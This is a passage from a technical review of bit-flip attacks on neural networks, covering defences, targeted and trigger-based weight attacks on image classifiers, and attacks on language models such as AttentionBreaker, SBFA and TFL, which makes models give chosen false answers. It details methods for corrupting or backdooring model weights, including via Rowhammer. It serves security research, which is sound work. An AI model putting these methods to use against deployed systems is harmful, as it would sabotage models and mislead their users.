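These defences can also reduce accuracy. According to *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022), clustering lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.16% to 91.01% before any attack. Doubling the network's width also made it harder to attack, but less so than clustering did.

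*RA-BNN* (2021) calls binary weights the most effective defence tried up to then, adversarial training included, and also makes the values that pass between layers binary. Such a network classifies poorly, so the method widens its layers during training to recover some of the accuracy. After 5,000 flips, ImageNet accuracy fell from 60.9% to 37.1% for *RA-BNN* and from 51.9% to 4.3% for a plain binary network. *RA-BNN* is clearly more robust, but even before the attack it was less accurate than the 8-bit ResNet-18 that Rakin and colleagues broke with 13 flips, although the architectures may differ.

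Almost all of this evidence comes from simulation. As of 2023, Dumont and colleagues knew of no defence designed against BFA that anyone had tested with real faults, whether from Rowhammer, lasers or disturbed clock and voltage signals. They compare this with the early years of adversarial examples, when new attacks regularly broke published defences. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a stronger form of assurance, a formal check of whether any set of flips within a given limit could change a network's answer. The check covers weights and also biases, which most bit-flip attacks ignore.

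Some attacks have already reduced the advantage of the defended networks. *ZeBRA*, which needs no real data, broke a clustered ResNet-20 with fewer flips than BFA. The defenses hinder attackers even less when they want particular mistakes instead of general failure. *T-BFA* (2020) reports that such an attack needed only about twice as many flips against clustering and five times as many against binary weights, and still succeeded more than 97% of the time.

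## Changing weights to misclassify chosen images

The Bit-Flip Attack can reduce a network to guessing, which its owner will probably notice. Some attackers would rather cause one particular mistake, such as making a face recognition system accept the wrong person, while the network otherwise works as before. FGSM can cause such a mistake by editing one picture. Changing a weight affects the network's output for every picture, so an attacker who changes weights must change the chosen image's label while keeping the other labels the same. Researchers call the second aim stealth.

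Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, achieved both aims on an ImageNet classifier with about seven bit flips per image.

### A loss for each aim

Bai and colleagues change only the last layer, and within it only the weights for two classes: the image's true class s and the target class t. The earlier layers stay the same, so the chosen image always reaches the last layer as the same list of values h. Its score for class k is zₖ = wₖ · h. Let m be the highest score that any class other than s had before the attack, and let r be a small margin. The first loss is

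L₁ = max(m + r − zₜ, 0) + max(zₛ − m + r, 0)

Suppose a picture scores 6 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", and the attacker wants the label "ship". Then m is 4. With a margin of 1, L₁ reaches zero when the score for "ship" has risen to 5 and the score for "cat" has fallen to 3. The score for "dog" stays at 4, so the model labels the picture "ship".

The second loss, L₂, is the ordinary classification loss on a set of other images with their correct labels. The whole problem is

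minimise L₁ + λL₂ over B′, subject to D(B, B′) ≤ k

where every entry of B′ must be 0 or 1. The constant λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to the other images, and k is the largest number of flips allowed. Bai and colleagues limit the flips because each one takes time on real hardware and may cause unusual activity that a defence can detect.

### Why the sign rule is not enough

Suppose the last layer receives the values (3, 2) for the chosen picture and (3, 0) for another picture, whose label should not change. The target class scores 2 below the leading class for both pictures. Its weight for each value is −0.05, and the step size is 0.01. Flipping the top bit of either weight raises it by 1.28, to 1.23.

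- Flipping it in the first weight raises the target score by 3.84 in both pictures, so both labels change.
- Flipping it in the second weight raises the target score by 2.56 in the chosen picture and by nothing in the other.

The second flip is clearly better, but ranking by the chosen picture's gradient puts the first flip on top, because 3 is larger than 2.

Unlike changing a pixel in FGSM, using one bit flip means giving up another. Choosing flips would still be easy if only L₁ mattered, because the last layer's scores are linear in the bits. Each flip would contribute a fixed amount, and the attacker could take the flips with the largest contributions. But L₂ is not linear. Two flips may cancel out on some images and add up on others, so the attacker has to judge them in combination. In ResNet-18 the two classes have 8,192 bits between them, which gives about 5 × 10²³ possible sets of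 seven, far too many to try.

### From yes-or-no bits to a continuous problem

Bai and colleagues use a general method for such problems, called ℓp-box ADMM. It lets each of the n bits take intermediate values during the search, and it replaces the rule that every bit must be 0 or 1 with two conditions:

- Every value lies between 0 and 1.
- The squared distances of the values from ½ add up to n/4.

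A value between 0 and 1 contributes at most ¼ to that sum, and exactly ¼ only at 0 or 1. The sum can therefore reach n/4 only if every value is 0 or 1, so the two conditions together are equivalent to the original rule. With two bits, the first condition describes a square and the second describes a circle that meets it only at the corners. The limit on flips also becomes a smooth formula, because the Hamming distance between two bit strings equals their squared L2 distance.

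The search keeps a working version of the bits and two copies, one for each condition. Each round has three steps:

1. Move each copy to the nearest point that satisfies its condition.
2. Change the working version by gradient descent to lower L₁ + λL₂, with penalties for differing from the copies and for exceeding k flips.
3. Adjust the penalties according to the disagreement that remains.

This search still uses the gradient, but the gradient's size now matters as well as its sign, and many bits can shift gradually before any of them settles at 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues cannot guarantee that the procedure converges, because gradient descent solves the second step only approximately, but it converged in their experiments.

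### Seven flips on ImageNet

They attacked an 8-bit ResNet-18 1,000 times, each time targeting a different ImageNet image. Every attack succeeded, with an average of 7.37 bit flips, and accuracy on the other images fell from 69.50% to 69.41%. They also adapted earlier methods to the same task and ran all of them on a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 92.16% accuracy.

| Method | ImageNet success | Flips | Accuracy after | CIFAR-10 success | Flips | Accuracy after |
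|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 100% | 7.4 | 69.41% | 100% | 5.6 | 88.20% |
| Gradient descent attack of 2017 | 100% | 18.5 | 69.26% | 99.8% | 26.8 | 86.73% |
| *T-BFA* | 79.3% | 24.6 | 68.71% | 98.7% | 9.9 | 87.56% |
| Fault sneaking attack | 99.7% | 441.2 | 69.27% | 98.9% | 185.5 | 88.38% |
| Retraining the last layer | 100% | 277,424 | 59.33% | 100% | 1,508 | 85.01% |

*T-BFA* and the fault sneaking attack had other goals originally, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them.

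The loss of 0.09 percentage points may also be more serious than it looks. The attack changes the scores of only two of the 1,000 classes, so it could hardly lower overall accuracy by much. In a test set of 50,000 images, with 50 per class, 0.09 points is about 45 images. If most of the errors fell in the two altered classes, the network could have become nearly useless for one of them. On CIFAR-10, where two classes are a fifth of the total, the attack lowered accuracy by four points, which an owner might well notice.

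Attacking an 8-bit VGG network on ImageNet took 69.9 flips. Bai and colleagues suggest that this is partly because VGG is wider, but doubling the width of ResNet-18 raised the number of flips only from 7.4 to 8.5, so width is probably not the main reason. Clustering the weights was a better defence, raising the number for ResNet-18 to 51.1, but the defended network's accuracy was only 63.62% before any attack.

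### A whole class, or several images

*T-BFA* sends every image of one class to another. It uses the progressive search of the Bit-Flip Attack with the sign reversed, flipping bits to lower the loss for the target label. A stealthy version adds a loss for the images of all other classes. The ImageNet test turned hens into geese:

| Network | Accuracy before | Flips without stealth | Accuracy after | Flips with stealth | Accuracy after |
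|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.23% | 16.7 | 32.13% | 27.3 | 59.48% |
| ResNet-34 | 75.5% | 9.3 | 23.74% | 40.3 | 58.33% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.01% | 13.0 | 1.19% | 45.3 | 33.99% |

Only one ImageNet picture in a thousand shows a hen, so nearly all of the lost accuracy is in classes that the attack was supposed to leave alone. Even the stealthy version lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by almost ten points. One likely reason is that the search can flip bits in any layer, and a change in an early layer affects every class. *T-BFA* suggests network size as a cause, since a small network like MobileNet-V2 has less room to satisfy both aims. The figures come from three runs on one pair of classes, and the number of bit flips varied widely.

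The same researchers also carried out the attack with Rowhammer on a desktop computer. Two bit flips in a VGG-11 network made it misclassify 98.6% of the images in one CIFAR-10 class as another class. Its accuracy on the remaining classes was 80.6%, about 11 points below the original.

The fault sneaking attack of Zhao and colleagues causes several chosen images to be mislabeled while keeping the labels of a second set of images fixed. How stealthy the attack is depends largely on the size of that second set. When they changed the labels of 16 digit images and kept those of 34 others fixed, accuracy on all digits fell from 99.5% to 29.7%. With 984 others kept fixed, it fell only to 96.9%.

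Zhao and colleagues count altered parameters instead of bits. Changing one digit's label without constraining other images took 222 of the last layer's 2,010 parameters, and keeping the labels of nine other images fixed raised this to 1,026. But when they changed the labels of up to four digits, the count tended to fall as the total number of images rose from 200 to 1,000. They think this is because the altered network has to stay closer to the original when there are more images.

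The method also gave only about ten images their intended labels, however many it targeted, probably because the last layer has too few parameters to change more. Ghavami, Movi and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping*, also object that an attack on images picked in advance does not adapt well to new ones. This should apply to Bai and colleagues' attack too, because a second photograph of the same face gives the last layer different input values, so the bit flips might not change its label.

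### Weight changes that act only on a trigger

An attacker doesn't need to choose images in advance if they use a trigger, a pattern such as a small coloured patch. The altered network classifies ordinary images correctly but gives the target label to any image that contains the trigger. This attack requires changing both the weights and the input.

*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) was the first attack to insert such a trigger by flipping bits in a finished network. It uses gradients to find which values entering the last layer most affect the target class. It then designs a patch that makes those values large, and retrains the corresponding weights so that images with the patch get the target label and clean images keep their own. The attacker flips the bits that differ between the old and new weights. Chen, Fu and colleagues report in *ProFlip* that TBT generates the patch with FGSM, so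 the attacker uses gradients on both the input and the weights.

In the best-known result, flipping 84 of the 88 million bits in a ResNet-18 made it classify 92% of CIFAR-10 test images with the patch as the target class. But those flips also lowered accuracy on clean images from about 92% to 82%. Keeping clean accuracy at 89% took 413 flips.

The attacker can also make the changes to the weights harder to notice by using a larger patch, which is easier to see in the image. When Rakin and colleagues enlarged the patch from 6% to 12% of the picture, with about the same number of flips, clean accuracy after the attack rose from 77% to 91% and the success rate from 89% to 96%. A very faint patch, which changed pixels by at most 0.2% of their range, still worked on 79% of images.

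Chen and colleagues reduced the number of bit flips to 12 on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet, with success rates above 94%. *TBT* fixes the number of weights to retrain and counts the flips afterwards. *ProFlip* changes one weight at a time, tests a range of values for it, and stops once the trigger works often enough. Both methods design the trigger before choosing which bits to flip, instead of optimising the two together. OneFlip, a 2025 attack, needs only one flip, but it targets floating-point weights instead of 8-bit ones.

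### Removing resistance to altered images

Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, change a network's weights to remove the protection that adversarial training gave it, while keeping its accuracy on ordinary images normal so that the owner sees no difference. Anyone who then attacks the network with FGSM or PGD is much more likely to succeed.

Their method resembles PGD applied to the weights, with each weight kept within a set percentage of its original value. The first steps only raise the loss on adversarial images. The later ones minimise the loss on clean images divided by the loss on adversarial ones, which restores accuracy while keeping robustness low. These are the results for an adversarially trained ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, with image changes of up to 8/255:

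| Largest change to each weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| none | 83% | 49% |
| 2% | 84% | 39% |
| 6% | 86% | 14% |
| 10% | 87% | 1% |
| 10%, in random directions | 81% | 45.5% |

Random changes to the weights do little harm, just as random noise in an image has little effect on how it is classified. The rise in clean accuracy makes sense because adversarial training increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and the attack largely reverses both effects. Pan's work on catastrophic overfitting found that ordinary training steps can accidentally cause a similar shift.

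Yu and colleagues also prove that such weights exist under certain conditions. For a network with one hidden layer, the proof relies on many small changes adding up, as FGSM does. The attacker chooses a direction v at right angles to the image x, with no entry larger than 1, and adds γv or −γv to the weights of every hidden unit, where γ is small. The network's output for x stays the same, because v · x = 0. For the altered image x + εv, each unit's weighted sum shifts by an extra εγ‖v‖², which is at least εγ(n − 1) for an image with n pixels. With enough hidden units, these shifts together outweigh the lead of the correct class. By a related theorem, an attacker can make a deep network's robustness arbitrarily low if it has enough layers. Consistent with this, the attack removed more robustness from a VGG19 with 32 extra layers than from the standard version, although it also reduced the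 deeper network's accuracy more.

An attacker could not realistically make this change through memory faults, because it adjusts nearly every weight. It would suit someone who can replace the whole weight file, such as a dishonest distributor of models.

Ghavami and colleagues pursue the same goal with bit flips. They extend the sign rule by computing two gradients for each bit, one for robustness and one for the loss on clean images, and consider a flip only if it would lower both. In LeNet-3, a small network, flipping 30 of 493,648 bits lowered robustness by 59.9% with a negligible loss of accuracy. They measure robustness using the gap between the two most probable classes, so this figure is not comparable with the accuracy under PGD in the table above. The result shows that an attacker can use the sign rule stealthily, at least when skipping bits on which the two aims conflict.

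### What stealth costs the attacker

| Attack | Images the attacker needs | Change to the weights | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, one ImageNet image | that image and 512 others | 7.4 flips | 69.50%, 69.41% |
| *T-BFA*, one ImageNet class | 25 of the class and 25 others | 27.3 flips | 69.23%, 59.48% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 16 CIFAR-10 images | those images and 984 others | over 2,565 flips, by *T-BFA*'s count | 79.5%, 76.4% |
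| Rakin and colleagues, any CIFAR-10 image with a trigger | 128 | 413 flips | 91.9%, 89.1% |
| Yu and colleagues, robustness on CIFAR-10 | 500 | up to 10% of each weight | 83%, 87% |

Data is the easiest requirement to meet, since a few hundred images are usually enough. On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues found that adding more images helped noticeably only up to about 200. Raising λ also protects the other images, but beyond a certain point the attack on the chosen image starts to fail.

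The number of flips is a more serious obstacle. If an attacker can make only 24 to 50 precise flips in several hours, as the estimates cited earlier suggest, then Bai and colleagues' attack, *ProFlip* and the stealthy hen-to-goose attack on ResNet-18 are feasible. *TBT* requires too many flips at 413, and so does its 84-flip version, which is also easy to notice.

All of these attackers know the network's weights, and those who rely on precise flips must also know where the weights are stored in memory. An attacker who edits images can often use a substitute model instead of the real weights, but these attackers choose which bits to flip based on the exact values stored. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) addresses attackers who do not know the weights.

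In this research, an attack usually counts as stealthy if accuracy on clean images stays high, but that hides it only from an owner who relies on accuracy tests. Rakin and colleagues note that existing methods for finding hidden triggers inspect a network before deployment, so they would miss bits flipped afterwards. Comparing the weights in memory with a clean copy would reveal even a single lasting flip, whatever its effect on accuracy, but the owner would have to keep repeating the comparison while the network runs.

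## Bit flips in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Even small language models have billions of weights, compared with 138 million in VGG16. With so much redundancy, a few wrong weights might hardly matter, and computing gradients takes far more memory than for an image classifier. A gradient-guided search is therefore less obviously useful to an attacker.

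If the weights are floating-point numbers, the attacker hardly needs to search. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped the top exponent bit of one random weight in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, and its accuracy on 50 mathematics problems fell from 78% to 6%. The choice of bit matters much more when a flip cannot make a weight enormous, either because the model has 8-bit weights or the attacker wants to avoid values that would stand out. After 27 random sign-bit flips, which change only whether a weight is positive or negative, the same model still solved 70% of the problems.

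### Scores that use the gradient

The Bit-Flip Attack's progressive search shortlists bits by their gradients, then tries flipping them. Within a layer of 8-bit weights, this shortlisting amounts to choosing the weight with the largest gradient, because flipping the top bit always moves a weight by 128 steps. In floating-point storage, flipping the same bit moves different weights by different amounts. Levy and colleagues showed that the gradient for an exponent bit is proportional to the weight times its gradient.

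Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, multiply the weight's gradient by the largest change that one flip could cause. They allow only flips that keep the weight within its layer's normal range:

ImpactScore = |∂L/∂w| × max |Δw|, subject to w_min ≤ w + Δw ≤ w_max

Their example is a 16-bit weight of 0.5 in a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1. Flipping the top exponent bit would give 32,768, which is out of range. Flipping the last fraction bit gives 0.500488, which is allowed but has almost no effect. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and this change of 1 is the largest an allowed flip can make. The weight's score is its gradient times its largest allowed change, so here the score equals the gradient. A second weight with three times the gradient but a largest allowed change of 0.1 would score 0.3 times as much, even though ranking by gradient alone would put it first.

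To avoid scoring every weight, the search sorts each layer's weights by gradient, largest first. It then multiplies each gradient by the width of the layer's range, which no allowed change can exceed, to get an upper bound on that weight's score. Once this bound falls below the hundredth-best score so far, no later weight in the layer can enter the top hundred, so the search skips the rest. In Qwen3-14B, this reduced the number of scores computed from 14.8 billion to 15,569. The attacker then tries each of the hundred candidates.

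Guo and colleagues found that a single flip reduced accuracy to zero on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, in all seven models they tested with 16-bit weights. But only 8 to 53 of each hundred candidate flips brought accuracy below chance, so testing the candidates matters as well as scoring them. On Qwen-1.8B with 32-bit weights, the ImpactScore search needed one flip to reduce accuracy to zero. Ranking by gradient alone worked less well. With the range limit, it took 13 flips to reduce accuracy to 1%. Without the limit, the search ended in a numerical error after four flips, with accuracy still at 73%. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also reports that its attack became less effective when ranking by gradient size replaced its more selective search.

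In *AttentionBreaker*, Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) reduced the MMLU accuracy of an 8-bit LLaMA3-8B-Instruct from 67.3% to 0% with three bit flips. They score each weight by a weighted sum of the magnitudes of the weight and its gradient. Unlike a product, this sum can rank a large weight highly even if its gradient is almost zero. An evolutionary search then varies and recombines sets of candidate weights, keeping the most damaging sets.

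Guo and colleagues computed the gradients for Qwen3-14B in 67 seconds on one data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. Their whole search for bits to flip took about 18 minutes, most of it spent on trial flips. Das and colleagues argue that recomputing gradients after every flip takes a prohibitive amount of computation in large models, but that seems overstated for models of this size.

### Ranking bits without gradients

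Galil and colleagues' basic method uses neither gradients nor data. It flips the sign bits of the largest weights, usually in the first few layers. Their reasoning is that training ends near a minimum of the loss, where the average gradient is close to zero, so the effect of a change depends mostly on the curvature H, the rate at which the gradient itself changes:

change in loss ≈ ½ × H × (change in weight)²

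Reversing the sign of a weight w changes it by −2w, so the loss rises by about 2Hw², where H is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w. If H is similar throughout a layer, reversing the weights largest in magnitude raises the loss most. The formula is reliable only for small changes, and reversing a layer's largest weight is not a small change, so the argument motivates the method more than it proves that it works.

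Two such flips reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 78% to zero. This model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and the two flips were in different subnetworks. Galil and colleagues suggest that the damage spreads because the model uses the corrupted internal values of earlier tokens when it processes later ones.

They also tried a variant that makes one forward and one backward pass on random input and adds a gradient-based term to the score. This reduced the number of flips needed to remove at least 90% of accuracy from 14 to 4 for Qwen3-4B and from 32 to 17 for the 8-billion-weight Nemotron Nano, but raised it from two to four for the 30-billion-weight model.

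In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose which weights to attack by using activations, the values that pass between layers, instead of gradients. They first find the layer that most changes the standard deviation of these values. They then score each weight in that layer by multiplying its size by the L2 norm of its inputs on some sample text. A weight of 0.02 whose inputs have a norm of 500 scores 10, while a weight of 0.5 whose inputs have a norm of 4 scores only 2. The attacker then tries flipping the top bits of the highest-scoring weights.

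Almalky and colleagues estimate that this takes about 34 GB of memory for LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 68 GB with gradients. A single bit flip reduced the MMLU accuracy of a 4-bit Llama-2-7B from 39.5% to 23.5%, about the level of guessing, though a 4-bit Mistral-7B required 24 flips.

In the paper's subtitle, "Without Knowledge of Gradients, Data, and Weights" refers to the victim's weights and data. The attacker still needs some public text and a public model with the same architecture as the victim. If the victim is a lightly retrained copy of that public model, the attacker already knows roughly what its weights are.

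| Method | Score for a weight | What the attacker needs for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search | gradient | the weights, sample text, repeated gradients |
| *SBFA* | gradient × largest allowed change | the weights, sample text, gradients |
| *AttentionBreaker* | gradient size plus weight size | the weights, sample text, gradients |
| Sign flips, one pass | weight size plus a gradient-based term | the weights, one pass on random input |
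| Sign flips, no pass | weight size, usually in early layers | the weights |
| *Invisible Hands* | weight size × activation size | a public model of the same architecture, public text |

### Five methods on three models

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, compared all of these methods except *SBFA* on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They took the top 64 bits from each method and simulated one flip at a time in software, restoring the original weights between flips. Before each flip, they converted the affected weight matrix to 8-bit integers. They then measured accuracy on 1,140 MMLU questions. The table shows how many of the 64 flips cut the model's accuracy by at least half.

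| Method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AttentionBreaker* | 1 | 0 | 62 |
| Progressive bit search | 0 | 3 | 44 |
| Sign flips, one pass | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Sign flips, no pass | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Invisible Hands* | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two methods that use gradients from real text found by far the largest number of damaging bits on Mistral-7B. The methods also search different parts of the model, so this result doesn't isolate the gradient's value. Both sign-flip methods searched only the first five blocks of layers, and *Invisible Hands* searched a single block. The two sign-flip methods give the fairest comparison because they share a search area. Adding a gradient, even one computed on random input, raised the number of damaging bits found on Mistral-7B from 1 to 12. On Llama-2-7B, it raised the number of flips that removed at least a tenth of accuracy from 0 to 12.

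The storage format probably explains part of the poor result for sign flips without a pass. In floating point, flipping the sign bit of a weight reverses it, so the change is twice the weight's size. In two's complement, flipping the top bit always changes the weight by 128 steps, whatever the weight's size. The largest value, 127, becomes −1, so the weight nearly disappears instead of reversing.

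The test may also understate the effectiveness of progressive search, which chooses each bit for the damage it adds to that of earlier flips. Wang and colleagues tried each bit alone.

An attacker who can change any bit at will needs only one damaging bit. With a copy of the model, the attacker can test all 64 candidates beforehand, so the one damaging bit that *Invisible Hands* found in Mistral-7B would be enough. A long list matters more when the hardware limits which bits can flip, as in the *GPUHammer* tests, because the attacker then has a better chance with 62 usable bits than with one.

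Gemma-2-2B was the hardest of the three models to damage. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models differ in their outlier activations, a few internal values much larger than the rest, but they did not test this. Guo and colleagues' results on the newer Gemma3-12B are partly consistent with Gemma models being more resistant. When they could change only its 8-bit weights, no single flip brought accuracy below chance, but one flip did when they could also change the parameters that an 8-bit model keeps in floating point, such as those that rescale values between layers.

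### Why perplexity and accuracy disagree

On Llama-2-7B, *AttentionBreaker* seems to have almost failed, with one success in 64. Perplexity gives a very different picture. It measures how badly a model predicts real text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always one eighth, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Llama-2-7B started at 8.43. After 61 of the 64 flips chosen by *AttentionBreaker*, its perplexity was at least 1,000, which means that it could no longer predict ordinary English.

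The accuracy measure does not show most of this damage. Llama-2-7B answered only 47.1% of the MMLU questions correctly before any attack, and guessing among four options gives 25%. A fall to guessing therefore removes 47% of its accuracy, just under the table's 50% threshold. For Mistral-7B, which started at 64.1%, the same fall removes 61%. Sixty-three of the 64 flips on Llama-2-7B removed between 10% and 50% of its accuracy, and most of them probably reduced it to guessing.

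The scoring method also matters. After 60 of these flips, Llama-2-7B's most likely token was not one of the letters A to D on at least 90% of questions, and was often a line break. If such answers had counted as wrong, accuracy would have been below 10%, so the scoring must have compared only the four letters. Guo and colleagues required the output to match the correct answer exactly, so a model that writes nonsense scores zero. Their 0% and Wang and colleagues' 25% may therefore describe equally broken models.

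Progressive search did badly on Llama-2-7B. Perplexity stayed below 100 for 62 of its 64 flips, and 60 of them removed less than a tenth of the accuracy. At least 14 of the flips that removed less than a tenth of the accuracy still made the model give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions. An owner could notice this by counting how often the model gives each answer, even if the accuracy looked normal.

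An attacker can also try to lower a model's task performance without raising its perplexity much. *SilentStriker* (2025) searches for bit flips that do this, so that the model gives wrong answers in fluent language.

### Vulnerable bits in related models

Developers often build vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by connecting an image-processing network to an existing language model and training the combination further. Wang and colleagues tested three vision-language models built on each of their language models. They flipped the bits they had already chosen, at the same positions in the same weight matrices. The table gives the number of flips, out of 64, that removed at least half of the accuracy on 300 questions about images. A range shows the lowest and highest counts among the three models.

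| Method | Built on Llama-2-7B | Built on Gemma-2 | Built on Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AttentionBreaker* | 64 | 0 | 62–63 |
| Progressive bit search | 2 | 5–6 | 33–46 |
| Sign flips, one pass | 9 | 0 | 9–12 |
| Sign flips, no pass | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Invisible Hands* | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The counts for Mistral-7B are close to those for the language model itself. For Llama-2-7B, the count for *AttentionBreaker* rises from 1 to 64, but this does not mean that the vision-language models are more fragile. The questions they are asked have no fixed options, so a broken model scores close to zero instead of 25%. The rise also supports the view that nearly all of these flips had already broken Llama-2-7B.

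Because of this carry-over, an attacker who can identify the public language model inside a product can do the search offline, without the product's own weights or any access to its answers. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in retrained image classifiers. However, the search gives only positions within the model, so the attacker would still have to find where the computer keeps those weights in memory.

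Damage also carries over between tasks. Guo and colleagues chose which bits to flip using MMLU questions, then tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on other tasks. Accuracy fell to zero on judging the tone of film reviews and on mathematics word problems. On a set of easier science questions, it fell from 79% to 32% for Llama and from 83% to 41% for Qwen. Almalky and colleagues found that their search selected nearly the same weights when it used different public datasets.

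Several methods have found vulnerable weights in similar parts of language models. Many of those that Guo and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B were in one matrix near the start of the model. Galil and colleagues' two flips in Qwen3-30B-A3B were in the same type of matrix, also in early layers. Protecting only the most vulnerable matrix would not be enough. When Guo and colleagues excluded it from the search, they still found 18 flips that each broke the model on their own, mostly in a neighbouring layer.

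### Making a model give a chosen wrong answer

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, used the ImpactScore to make models answer falsely when asked who the first US president was or which mountain is the highest. They computed the loss only on the words of the false answer. For each of the hundred best candidates, they measured how much the flip lowered this loss and applied a penalty for any harm to unrelated questions or text. They kept the candidate that best balanced lowering the loss against avoiding harm, then repeated the search.

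Changing both answers took between 3 and 14 flips in models with 8 to 14 billion weights. These flips were all in the last layer, which turns the model's internal values into scores for tokens. When the search could use every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it needed 4 flips instead of 13, but accuracy on mathematics word problems was zero afterwards, compared with 65%.

Some false answers are easier to produce than others. Four flips made Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, a later president, and Mount Chimborazo, a real mountain. The unrelated names "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32 flips, and accuracy on the mathematics problems was 60% instead of 81%. The model already assigned the plausible names a higher probability, so the attack had less to change.

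This attack requires the most knowledge of the victim model, including its exact weights, gradients, and sample questions and answers. Other researchers have found that bit flips can also weaken a model's safety training.

Guo and colleagues went beyond simulation and used Rowhammer on a desktop computer with DDR3, an older type of main memory, and found about 5.5 million bits they could flip. The computer had 8 GB of memory, roughly what the weights of an 8-billion-weight model occupy at 8 bits each. This result is weak evidence about servers that run language models on graphics processors.

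### Larger and newer models

Wang and colleagues tested three models from 2023 and 2024, with between two and seven billion weights. They simulated flips of chosen bits, which leaves open whether anyone could cause the same flips in hardware. Their 8-bit format uses one step size for a whole weight matrix. Many deployed models use a separate step size for each row or small block, which would make most flips change a weight by less.

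None of these experiments tested a current frontier system. The largest model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in 2025. Up to that size, having more weights has given no clear protection. Guo and colleagues found 53 single flips that each broke the 16-bit Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU, 15 for the 4-billion-weight version, 38 for the 8-billion one and 40 for the 14-billion one. Extending this to models many times larger would be a guess. The leading commercial models would also be harder to attack because their developers do not publish the weights, and carry-over helps only if there is a related public model to search.

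## Perturbing inputs and weights together

Researchers have mostly studied changes to inputs and changes to weights separately, and have developed separate defences. A single defence might be enough if networks that withstood one kind of change also withstood the other. In experiments, training against weight changes has given only limited protection from altered images, and training against altered images has sometimes made networks more sensitive to weight changes. There is still some mathematical reason to expect protection to carry over, because a network begins by multiplying inputs by weights, and changing either one changes the product.

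### Two ways to change a score

Inputs and weights play the same role in a linear score w · x. Changing every input by up to ε can move the score by at most ε‖w‖₁, and changing every weight by up to ε can move it by at most ε‖x‖₁. In the toy model with x = (1, 2) and w = (0.5, −0.25), ‖w‖₁ is 0.75 and ‖x‖₁ is 3. With ε at 0.1, an input attack lowers the score by 0.075 and a weight attack lowers it by 0.3.

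This doesn't mean the weights are four times as vulnerable, because the same ε can be a small change to an input and a large change to a weight. In the earlier example with 784 pixels and weights of 0.05 or −0.05, a change of 0.1 is a tenth of a pixel's range but twice the size of any weight.

An attacker who changes both gets the two separate effects and an extra term. If Δ is the change to the weights and δ the change to the inputs, then

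(w + Δ) · (x + δ) = w · x + w · δ + Δ · x + Δ · δ

In the toy model, the last term happens to be zero, so the joint attack lowers the score by 0.375. With 784 inputs, changing each pixel by 0.1 and each weight by 0.01 could move the score by up to 0.784 through the last term alone.

### Matching an input change with a weight change

The first layer of a fully connected network computes Wx + b, where W has one row of weights for each unit and b holds the biases. An image attack that adds d to x changes the result to W(x + d) + b. An attacker who leaves the image alone can produce exactly the same values by replacing W with

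W′ = W + W d xᵀ / ‖x‖²

Here xᵀ is the image written as a row, and ‖x‖² is its squared L2 norm. Multiplying W′ by x gives Wx + W d (xᵀx) / ‖x‖². Since xᵀx equals ‖x‖², the result is Wx + Wd, which is W(x + d). The later layers receive the same values in both cases, so the network's output is the same, however nonlinear those layers are.

In the toy model, FGSM with ε = 0.1 adds d = (−0.1, 0.1) to the inputs and changes the score by −0.075. The matching weight change is −0.075 × (1, 2) / 5 = (−0.015, −0.03). The new weights, (0.485, −0.28), give the original image a score of 0.485 − 0.56 = −0.075.

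Every adversarial image can therefore be matched by a change to the weights, with two exceptions. A black image has x = 0, so changing the first-layer weights has no effect on it and the attacker must change a bias instead. A convolutional layer reuses a few weights at every position, so changing them usually cannot produce the required change at all positions at once.

The formula also gives the smallest weight change that works, measured by the L2 norm. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove this as part of a more general result about changing any one layer. The size of the change is ‖Wd‖ / ‖x‖, so a bright image needs a smaller weight change than a dark one. Under the max norm, the smallest change instead follows the sign rule, moving every weight by the same amount, with signs that depend on the image. For the toy model, this change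 is (−0.025, −0.025).

If the attacker adds the same d to every image, no change to W is needed, because

W(x + d) + b = Wx + (b + Wd)

Adding the same perturbation d to every image has the same effect as shifting the first-layer biases by Wd, where W is the first-layer weight matrix, apart from any clipping of pixel values to their allowed range. An attacker limited to one perturbation for all images would therefore be no more powerful than one who could change only the first-layer biases.

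### When no input change matches

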